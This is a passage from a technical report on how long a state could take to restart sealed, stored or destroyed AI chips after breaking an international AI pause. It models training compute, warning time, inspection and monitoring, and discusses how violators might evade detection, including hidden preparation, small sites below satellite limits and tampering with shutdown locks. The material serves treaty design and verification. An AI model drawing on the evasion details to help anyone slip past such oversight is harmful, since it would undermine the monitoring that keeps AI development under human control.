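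China would need 59 months to make a million H100-equivalents at 20,000 a month, so destruction would add almost four years. That estimate is probably too high, because a government with four years would expand its factories and would install most of the chips before the last ones arrived. Still, destruction clearly delays China far more than the United States if the forbidden cluster is very large.

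A large state could probably find enough chips for the smallest cluster in permitted or undeclared use, since 10,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.05 percent of the world's stock. Destruction may therefore add less than the calculated eight months to the breakout time for that cluster.

### Hidden preparation

If the state has quietly equipped a hall, bought switches and trained its technicians before it breaks any seals, W and S fall to zero and installation takes about five weeks. A breakout with complete racks then takes about two months instead of four. If the chips are sealed in a hall whose owner has serviced the cooling and kept its staff in practice, the cluster could be working within a month.

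The same preparation barely helps a state that has destroyed its chips. If plants have switched to other products, breakout still takes about 13 months, because the preparation does not shorten the time needed to replace the chips. Destroying chips rather than sealing them therefore adds about 11 months to a well-prepared violator's breakout time, slightly more than the ten months it adds for an unprepared one.

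To break out faster, the state would have to prepare the chips themselves. A stock of high-bandwidth memory would shorten the breakout to about 11 months, but most of that memory goes into AI chips, so an unexplained stock would look suspicious. Finished accelerators would save much more time, though making or buying them would usually already violate the agreement.

This is a reason to judge an agreement by what it allows before a breakout as well as by the state of the chips. Storing racks looks safer when the other parties also limit spare switches and empty high-power halls. If they don't, the network and site times in the main table offer little protection.

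### Emergency mobilisation

A government could also treat the breakout as a national emergency. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could bring growth in training compute forward by two years.

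A government can pay for more chips, power and staff, but some of the work has to happen in order, so two years' faster growth doesn't mean a breakout two years shorter. Money and priority would help most with a stored stockpile, where crews could work around the clock and commandeer halls, switches and transceivers. If the stockpile held complete racks, the breakout time would approach its low estimate of two months.

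Even with mobilisation, making chips from blank wafers would take about nine months, because extra workers can't start one layer of a chip before the previous one is finished. If plants were making other chips, mobilisation would shorten an American breakout after destruction only from about 11 months to ten, whereas it would cut the time with stored racks almost in half.

Much better automation could shorten the time needed to rebuild a dismantled chip plant. Forethought argues that under Plan A, billions of robots might quickly build chip plants, which would then supply new data centres. Plan A would therefore put both robots and chip plants in zones that the other side could easily destroy. If robots could build plants this quickly by the late 2030s, the four to six years assumed for rebuilding a dismantled plant would be far too long.

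### Sabotage by the departing custodian

Foreign inspectors guarding a stockpile might damage it before the owner expels them. The reference cluster fills about 1,560 racks. Ten inspectors working separately, each taking two minutes to ruin a rack, would finish in just over five hours. If they had to disable all 12,500 servers individually, at two minutes each, they would need more than 40 hours, and the owner would probably stop them long before that.

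Partial damage to the accelerators wouldn't delay breakout much. If inspectors ruined half of them, the owner could still start a cluster of 50,000 on the original schedule. Inspectors would cause a longer delay by destroying equipment that the whole cluster shares. Destroying the scale-out network in a sealed hall would raise the central breakout time from two months to about four, since the owner would have to collect replacements and retest the connections.

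An electronic lock could disable every chip at once. According to Forethought, American chips under Plan A would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same messages from the United States. Finke also describes proposals in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it.

If such a lock held, a violator could not use the stored chips and would have to replace them, which takes as long as replacing destroyed ones. If the violator broke the lock within a month, the lock would not delay a breakout with racks, because the network and site take two months anyway. A lock that took six months to break would lengthen that breakout to eight months. Nobody has tested such a lock against a determined state with physical access to the chips.

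Forethought warns that a violator might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in advance. This should be harder with sealed chips than with running ones, since the owner can't touch them. But the owner could practise on other chips of the same model, or tamper with the stockpile before inspectors applied the seals. A lock would also let a rival disable the stockpile after a false alarm, which might make some governments refuse to join.

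### The inputs that matter most

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their central values. The table shows which input affects each row most.

| Starting state | Most important input | Change | Effect on breakout time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off in place | Condition of the hall | Neglected instead of maintained | 2 to 5 |
| Complete racks | Availability of a site | Converts an ordinary building instead of using an AI hall | 4 to 10 |
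| Loose accelerators | Boards with scale-up switches | Has to replace them | 8 to 19 |
| Chips destroyed while chip plants run | What the plants are making | AI chips instead of other chips | 14 to 4 |
| Chips destroyed and chip plants stopped | Condition of the plants | Dismantled instead of idle | 22 to 65 |

The list omits how long the chips have been in storage because even the high loss rate of 2 percent a year mainly adds repair work, which teams can do while others prepare the site.

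The range is widest for destroyed chips, because their breakout time depends on the chip plants. Destruction gives no more delay than storing racks if the plants still make AI chips, but a breakout takes more than five years if the parties dismantle the plants. This dependence supports the tighter trade restrictions on chip-making equipment proposed in Article VI of *If Anyone Builds It*.

### Published estimates

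Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long restarting stored AI chips would take. Barnett and Scher raise questions about breakout time but don't answer them, and Forethought gives no restart time for the chips in Plan A's cold storage.

Scher and colleagues give the closest figure for destruction, a "decade or more" to rebuild the chips and their whole supply chain. This report's high estimate is 89 months, or almost seven and a half years. It is shorter because it assumes the companies that build chip-making machines are still in business.

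*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, uses the term differently, to mean the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI models to gravely dangerous ones, such as systems that can improve themselves without human help. The post calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years, partly because a breakout estimated to take three years might take only one. It also explains that tighter chip limits could compensate for a more capable starting model. For example, a pause that allowed GPT-6 might need to cap chips at half the number that would suit a pause at the weaker Fable 5.0.

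That measure includes the research after the cluster starts working, so it should be longer than the times estimated here. But the central estimates for all three forms of storage are below nine months, so most of the two to three years would have to come from the research. If the estimates here were also too long by a factor of three, even destroying the chips and idling the plants would delay the cluster by only about seven months.

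Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that cheats can catch up. In Gan's example, it would need 12 months at the start but only 5.74 after two years. This leaves less time to respond, so deterring a violation takes more monitoring. Once the follower could catch up in under 6.89 months, after about 19 months of pause, the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to at least one country.

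Gan assumes that the follower's chips are running at the start. If they were all sealed, and new ones went straight into storage, the follower would have to restart them before it could catch up. Adding the central estimate for the reference cluster to Gan's figure after two years gives 7.7 months for chips powered off in place and 9.7 months for complete racks. Both are above the threshold, so in this example storage alone would keep the agreement worthwhile for longer, without destroying any chips. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumed cost of monitoring. Gan finds that if this cost doubles, the two countries would not cooperate voluntarily even at the start.

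## Training compute gained in the first months

A violator wants a cluster for the training it can do. To find the total, add up the following product for each stage of the build-up:

training compute = working chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

At 40 percent utilisation, the full reference cluster performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If crews bring the chips into use steadily over three months, on average half of them are running, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of what the full cluster would complete in that time.

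If the cluster followed the schedule of Colossus 1, the first quarter of the cluster would complete 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 22 days before the rest was ready. That is 19 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

If only 77,600 chips still work after ten years of storage and failures halt training a fifth of the time, monthly training compute falls to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Hours to break the limit, months to match the frontier

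The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve monitored runs, those above 10²² FLOP, in writing in advance.

The next table compares these thresholds with Epoch AI's estimates for well-known models. Epoch AI rates the estimates for Llama and Grok 3 as high-precision, those for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as low-precision, and the one for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

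| Threshold or model | Training FLOP | Time on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and approval | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 42 minutes |
| Ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 19 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 44 days |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 months |

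Lower-precision arithmetic doesn't help a violator stay under the limits. The draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the operations actually performed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. An 8-bit run at the same utilisation would therefore pass the ban threshold in three and a half hours.

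Exceeding the training limit gives a violator very little by itself. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Anyone can already download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and a violator starting from scratch with 2024 methods would need 11 days just to match it.

Matching the largest models takes much longer. The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The reference cluster would take about five months to match it. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the reference cluster two years.

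In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, compared with about five for the reference cluster. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI found that a unified American project could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. The reference cluster would need about 240 years for the same run. A violator competing at that scale would have to reopen a far larger stockpile or keep building.

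### Totals over two years

Time in the table below starts at the first forbidden act. The table uses the central estimates of breakout time: two months for chips powered off in place, four for complete racks, and 14 for destroyed chips if plants have switched to other products. Totals are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP and exclude training done before the full cluster works.

| Starting state | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
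|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off in place | 1 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Complete racks | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Chips destroyed, replacements with the same total capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Chips destroyed, one B200 for each H100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

Storing the chips in racks instead of leaving them in their hall reduces the violator's training compute by 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Destroying them reduces it by another 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4, if the replacement cluster is no faster than the old one. A violator with chips stored in racks would pass Grok 4's total after nine months, and one that had to replace its chips would pass it after 19 months.

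The range of breakout times makes these totals very uncertain. After a year, a violator with complete racks could have gained anywhere from zero to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the plants were still making AI chips, the totals for destroyed chips would be the same as for complete racks.

### When newer chips overtake old ones

A state that replaces its chips starts later but may have a faster cluster. If the old cluster starts after s months and the new one after d months, and the new one is r times as fast, their totals are equal at

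d + (d − s)/(r − 1)

months. Replacing each H100 with a B200 makes the cluster about 2.3 times as fast. With start dates of four and 14 months, the new cluster catches up after just under 22 months, when both have completed about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Against a cluster restarted in its own hall after two months, it needs just over 23.

If the hall's power supply limits the new cluster to 1.6 times the old one's speed, it catches up with the stored racks in total training compute after about 31 months. If the plants were idle and the new cluster took 22 months to build, it would need three years to catch up, even with one B200 for each H100.

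Which state finishes first therefore depends on the size of the training run. The stored racks finish a run the size of Grok 4's about seven months earlier than the B200s, but the B200s finish a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP after 25 months, compared with 29 for the racks.

The older a sealed stockpile is, the sooner a cluster of new chips would catch up with it in total training compute. If the stockpile had been sealed for ten years and new chips did 14 times as much work for the same power, the new cluster would catch up within a month of starting. This could happen only if the agreement let companies keep improving their chips.

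The comparison also assumes that the state with stored racks uses only those racks. In practice, it could train on the old chips while it waited for new ones, and would then keep its lead of about 10²⁷ FLOP, minus any training it lost while crews swapped the racks. A cluster of 100,000 B200s would complete that amount in just over four months, so the ten-month head start would shrink by more than half when measured in time on the new hardware.

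### What the total leaves out

Saved weights carry over earlier training that isn't included in the total, which is why the draft treaty's limit for older models is ten times lower. Scher and colleagues think states can prevent large modifications even to models whose weights are public.

Better algorithms could have a larger effect. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the reference cluster could match Grok 4 in about 16 days instead of five months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the arithmetic needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of average progress. A violator with one such discovery could gain more than by doubling its cluster.

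Larger training runs account for only part of the growth in what AI systems can do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the "cognitive labour" from AI models grows more than twentyfold a year through a combination of larger training runs, more efficient training, improvements made after the main training run, and more computing power for running the models.

A violator can use some of its chips to run AI models that do research. If each accelerator produces 1,000 tokens a second, a tenth of the reference cluster could run 100,000 copies of a model at 100 tokens a second each, though the largest models would probably run more slowly. The copies could write code, design experiments and look for better algorithms, but the training total would not include this work.

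Using a tenth of the chips to run copies of an AI researcher would cut training compute by a tenth. The violator would make up for this loss once the copies had made training 11 percent more efficient. Historically, the whole field has taken about five weeks to improve efficiency that much. Whether 100,000 copies could match that progress depends on how capable they are and how much computing power their experiments need, since they can't test their ideas without spare chips.

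### Two assumptions about research speed

One main reason estimates of a violator's gain differ is disagreement over how much extra computing power speeds up research. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it, so four times the computing power doubles the pace and ten times raises it about 3.2-fold. Forethought reports a higher estimate from the AI Futures Project, in which each tenfold increase in computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold.

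The difference grows quickly when the rules are applied to large increases:

| Increase in computing power | Pace under Gan's rule | Pace under the AI Futures Project's estimate | A year of research would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 8.5 or 7.4 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 115 or 73 days |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times | 37 or 15 days |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 625 times | 3.7 days or 14 hours |

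Suppose a state does its research on 10,000 H100-equivalents and then reopens enough racks to bring its total to 100,000. Those racks could be working ten months before replacements for destroyed chips would be. In those ten months, the state would do as much research as it previously did in 32 months under Gan's rule, or 50 under the other estimate. Destroying the chips would therefore deny it 22 or 40 months' worth of research at the old pace.

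The stockpile would matter far less to a state that could already use a million H100-equivalents for research. Adding 100,000 would raise its pace by only 5 to 7 percent, which amounts to less than one extra month of research over the same ten months. A violator could gain more by switching chips from serving customers to research. Gan assumes that a leading company uses half its computing power for research that makes models more capable. A government that used all of it for that research would raise the pace by a factor of 1.4 or 1.6, even without the stockpile.

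### Idle chips and a faster race

Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate to criticise Plan A, under which computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, companies and governments could use all that capacity for the research the deal had restricted. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040 than without the extra hardware. One that would have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033, or as little as a day in 2040.

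Under Gan's rule, the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. That is still very fast, so Forethought's concern applies under either rule, but only if research keeps speeding up as computing power grows ten-thousandfold, well beyond anything developers have tried. It may not, because some experiments have to run in sequence and extra chips can't always shorten them.

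Forethought adds that more hardware would let more companies and countries attempt a fast intelligence explosion, so each would have more reason to fear that another would go first. It also considers that a shortage of computing power might otherwise prevent such an explosion, in which case the extra chips could create a danger that would not have existed without the deal. However, if AI were already almost certain to cause human extinction, a faster explosion could hardly make the outcome worse.

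The argument is weaker for a sealed stockpile that stays the same size. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027, and the reference cluster would be a thousandth of that. If a deal collapsed with that many chips running, having destroyed the sealed ones would barely slow the race. But if an agreement had sealed nine-tenths of all chips and stopped production, unsealing them would give the world ten times as much computing power, and research could go three to five times faster.

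### Evidence for the two rules

Neither figure comes from a measurement. Gan lists the square-root rule among the model's assumptions, and Forethought repeats the AI Futures Project's estimate without showing how the project reached it.

The figures also describe slightly different things. Gan's rule gives the pace of research at a fixed level of AI ability, while the AI Futures Project's estimate covers a whole intelligence explosion. In Gan's model, going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. Starting with ten times the computing power would shorten this to about eight months. This gain is 2.3-fold rather than 3.2-fold because computing power doubles every six months in the model, and the slower project has more months to benefit from that growth.

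Past growth provides a rough check on both rules. If companies' research computing had grown fivefold a year, as their largest training runs did, research should have sped up about 2.2-fold every year under Gan's rule and about threefold under the other. Scher and colleagues instead use a steady rate of algorithmic progress, so both rules may overstate the effect of more chips. But new ideas may also have become harder to find, so that companies needed more computing power to keep the same pace. In that case, a violator that suddenly got ten times as many chips would speed up sharply at first, then slow down as it used up the easier discoveries.

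Better data may soon be available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. Researchers could compare these estimates with how quickly each developer's algorithms improve, though companies keep many of their best methods secret.

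## How much warning other states would get

Other governments can deny a violator these gains only if they notice the breakout in time to act. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a large training run needs so many chips and so much power and coordination that it can leave evidence before the model is finished. The paper adds that finding the run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

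### Signs in the order they appear

The table below uses the central estimates for the reference cluster, which are four months for complete racks and 14 months for destroyed chips if plants have switched to other products. It assumes that the state starts no work early.

| Sign | Stored as complete racks | Chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | Months earlier, if the state gives it | Same |
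| Expelled inspectors | First day | First day, at chip plants |
| Broken seals | First day | None |
| Chip plants change products | None | From the first day |
| Hiring | First weeks | By month 10 |
| Orders for optical parts | Months 0–2 | By months 10–12 |
| Power and cooling works | Months 0–2 | By months 10–12 |
| Movement of racks | Around month 2 | Around month 12 |
| Heat and electricity use | Months 2–4 | Months 12–14 |

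A broken seal appears on the first day and is hard to explain away. Heat and electricity use are also strong evidence, but they reach their full level only when the cluster is working. Most of the signs in between have innocent explanations, since banks routinely replace switches and utilities routinely install transformers. These signs are stronger evidence in combination, especially if racks are also leaving a monitored warehouse. Moving all 1,560 racks would take 156 lorry loads if each lorry carried ten.

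Other states may detect a breakout from the people involved before they detect any equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, and propose monitoring where those people work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. If several hundred AI researchers left their posts in the same month, other governments would want to know why. Technicians' moves would reveal less, because ordinary data centres hire them too. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well.

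### Notice of withdrawal

A state that leaves openly may give the longest warning. Finke set his four-month notice period to match the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre.

Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements Finke compares. Among the treaties he reviews, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, while the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Paris climate agreement require one year. The START nuclear treaty required six months, and its successor, New START, required three.

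If the departing state kept its chips sealed until the notice expired, the other members would have about six months before chips powered off in place were working again, eight months for complete racks, and 18 for destroyed chips. But they couldn't reopen their stockpiles until their own notice had expired, so they would have to give notice almost at once. A clause releasing everyone when one member leaves would remove this problem.

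A notice period doesn't help against a state that ignores it, and governments can dispute whether a withdrawal is valid. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then took the notice back before the period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many members still don't recognise it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

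### Detection limits

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre resembles that of a hospital or hotel.

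The 10 MW figure is based on one open-source study. Its image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that if a state hides its facilities, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be hard to hide.

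The reference cluster draws at least ten times the 10 MW limit, so satellites should normally detect its building. It is unclear how soon analysts would recognise the building's purpose, because the study tested whether a classifier could identify data centres, not how quickly anyone would notice a new one or a change in how an existing one was used.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power at that level. High consumption can therefore support a suspicion but can't show that a site is training AI.

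A site at the satellite limit would exceed the compute threshold in the MIRI draft's training ban in about three days, probably before anyone noticed. It would need almost ten months to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives other states much longer to find it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips and their supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together.

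### Warning time for stored and destroyed chips

The three parts of warning time combine as follows:

warning time = P + B − D

P is the length of visible preparation before the first forbidden act, and B is the breakout time. D is the detection delay, the time from the first visible sign until other states conclude that a breakout is under way.

Suppose a state has complete racks in a warehouse and makes no visible preparations. Cameras show the broken seals on the first day, and other governments need three days to agree on what has happened. Subtracting those three days (0.1 months) from the 4-month breakout time leaves them 3.9 months of warning.

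Suppose the state first spends six months lawfully preparing a hall and a network, which shortens the breakout to two months. If other governments recognise the plan after three months, they have 6 + 2 − 3 = 5 months of warning. If they wait until the state breaks the seals, they have 1.9 months. Preparation can therefore lengthen the warning if governments act on ambiguous evidence, or halve it if they wait. An agreement could make the evidence less ambiguous by requiring members to declare new high-power halls and large purchases of switches.

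If the chips have been destroyed, breakout takes 14 months from when a plant begins to make forbidden accelerators. If inspectors at the plant notice within a month, other states have at least 13 months of warning. If nobody notices until new racks reach the hall after 12 months, they have two months.

| Case | P | B | D | Warning time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete racks, no preparation | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
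| Complete racks, preparation recognised after three months | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Complete racks, preparation ignored until seals break | 6 | 2 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Destroyed chips, noticed at the plant | 0 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Destroyed chips, noticed at the hall | 0 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Undeclared chips, noticed after three months | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The detection delays are assumptions. If a state has not prepared for breakout, destroying chips gives other states more warning than storing racks, as long as they notice the new chip production within about ten months. That seems likely if inspectors are already at the plants.

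The last row is the same whether a state stores or destroys its declared chips. A violator with 100,000 undeclared accelerators doesn't need to break seals or manufacture chips, so the first sign may be work on the data hall or the network. The three-month delay in that row comes from the Washington Institute's nuclear figures and could be quite different for AI.

### What inspectors have to watch

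A stockpile is at a known location. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that intelligence agencies probably already know where large AI data centres are. The equipment for guarding such sites is also familiar. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. One seal for each rack in the reference cluster would increase the number of seals by about 7 percent.

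Inspectors would have to monitor sealed chips almost continuously. Nuclear inspectors can use a state's breakout time to decide how often to visit, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains. Chips powered off in place could be working in two months, or within one if the owner had kept the hall and staff ready. Inspectors who came every three months might find the cluster already training. Resident inspectors or cameras that transmit every day would avoid this, but they would have to stay for as long as the chips existed.

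If the chips are destroyed, inspectors have no stockpile to guard, but they have to watch chip plants, memory makers, packaging lines and imports, and keep looking for accelerators missing from the original count. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes this supply chain as fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Plants may keep making phone chips, but inspectors could distinguish AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix arithmetic circuits. Scher and colleagues call developing chip production "a lengthy and conspicuous process", which fits a state with no plants better than one that only has to change what its existing plants make.

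Monitoring also exposes secrets. Daley warns that inspectors at a working data centre could learn how a company trains its models and how quickly the state could mobilise its chips. Sealed chips are idle, so cameras on them reveal little beyond their type and number. A chip plant has many more trade secrets, so governments might accept close monitoring of a stockpile more readily than of their chip industry.

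States would still have to agree on how much uncertainty to tolerate. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements rather than technical findings. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

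### Gan's shrinking response window

The time available to respond can shrink during a pause even if everyone complies. In Gan's model of two countries six months apart, the follower secretly resumes its research while the leader waits.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Learning from the leader provides 81 percent of its progress at first but slows as the gap narrows. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is

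(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that closes each month through learning from the leader, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If learning from the leader initially contributes about four times as much as its own research, the follower takes twice as long to catch up as the size of the lead suggests. A six-month lead therefore lasts 12 months.

The full model adds growth in computing capacity. If capacity doubles every six months for two years, it grows 16-fold, and under Gan's square-root rule the follower's own research goes four times as fast. The catch-up time falls to 5.74 months, although the gap in ability hasn't changed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a similar effect for a single company, which resumes with more computing power after a pause and reaches later milestones faster.

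The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter the follower. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers and 1.0 for an open race. If the leader detects the breakout in time, it restarts and the result is a race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, m × w has to be 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

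Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating after monitoring costs |
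|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, cooperation pays less than the 1.0 from racing, so both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring.

These inputs are illustrative, and Gan says the values he assigns to survival and control aren't based on evidence, so the dates don't forecast how long a real agreement would last. If computing capacity doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would fail at month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for the agreement to work even at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8.

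In the model, a detection chance of only 32 percent is also enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But a follower that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of catching up before anyone found out. Governments worried about a single catastrophic AI model would probably want much better odds of detection.

### A sealed reserve in the model

Gan doesn't include stored chips, so the following calculation is this reference's own extension of his model. Suppose all the chips that the follower would use for research are in sealed storage, and new chips join them. If the follower breaks the seals at month d and needs s months to restart, its research resumes at month d + s. The leader needs ℓ months to restart its own research. The response window is then

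s + T(d + s) − ℓ

where T is the catch-up time in Gan's model for the month when the follower's research resumes. The table uses the central restart estimates of two months for chips powered off in place and four for complete racks, with T interpolated between his published values.

| Follower's chips | Leader's chips | Window at month 0 | At month 12 | At month 24 | Cooperation lasts until month |
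|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 19 |
| Powered off in place | Running | 13.4 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 26 |
| Complete racks | Running | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 28 |
| Powered off in place | Powered off in place | 11.4 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 17 |
| Complete racks | Complete racks | 10.8 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 15 |
| Running | Powered off in place | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 11 |

If the racks are complete and the leader's chips are running, month 28 is the last month at which the follower would still have time to catch up before the planned end of Gan's 36-month pause.

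Storage lengthens the window only if the leader can respond without reopening its own stockpile. If both countries store their chips the same way, their restart times cancel out, and the window is slightly shorter than with running chips because computing capacity keeps growing while the follower restarts. Adding two months to the 5.74-month catch-up time therefore overstates the benefit of storage.

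Stopping chip production would help more in this model. Without growth in computing capacity, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more, however long the pause lasted.

If the stockpiles were destroyed and plants were making other chips, the United States would need about 11 months to build a new reference cluster and China about 16. The United States could therefore start about five months after China and still finish at the same time, while China would finish about five months late even if it started when the United States did.

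### Responses that fit the window

How much time governments need depends on the response they choose and how quickly they can agree on it. *AI breakout time* calls for at least a year because human institutions react slowly. In the warning table, none of the cases where chips are stored gives that much time. Destroying the chips does, if inspectors notice new production within two months.

A rival's most direct response is to restart its own stockpile. If both sides hold complete racks and the rival takes a month to decide, its cluster starts working about a month after the violator's. By then the violator has completed roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival could avoid that delay by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a restart, though this would make a false alarm more dangerous.

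A government that fears the race itself may not want to restart when another state breaks out. When Gan replaces the milder risks in his payoffs with those from his main scenario, an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a three-year pause. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation works only from then until month 10.4.

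Scher and colleagues would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or loss of market access. These measures could persuade a government to stop, but they can't physically delay a cluster that needs only racks from a warehouse and switches from ordinary data centres. Sanctions can be announced quickly but take effect slowly, so four months may be too short for economic pressure to work.

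Cutting off supply works better against a state that has destroyed its chips than against one that has sealed them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip plants and cloud access could deter and detect violations even if some countries didn't join. Losing imported memory could increase the time China needs to replace a reference cluster from three months to 10.5, even if its AI chip lines kept running. The same cutoff would hardly delay a state with complete racks in storage, but it could still delay one with loose accelerators, because that state would need new servers and perhaps foreign switch chips.

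Of the responses considered here, only force could stop a cluster built entirely from domestic parts. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on the treaty proposal, includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures against violators. A sealed hall is a single known target, and so is a warehouse until the racks are moved. If the chips had been destroyed instead, the main targets would be chip plants that also supply phones and computers. Attacking those plants would do more economic damage, but governments would have longer to try other measures first. An attack on a stockpile or a chip plant in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. With only two to four months of warning, leaders would have little time to check the evidence and negotiate before deciding whether to take that risk.

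## Restart times of sealed and destroyed nuclear equipment

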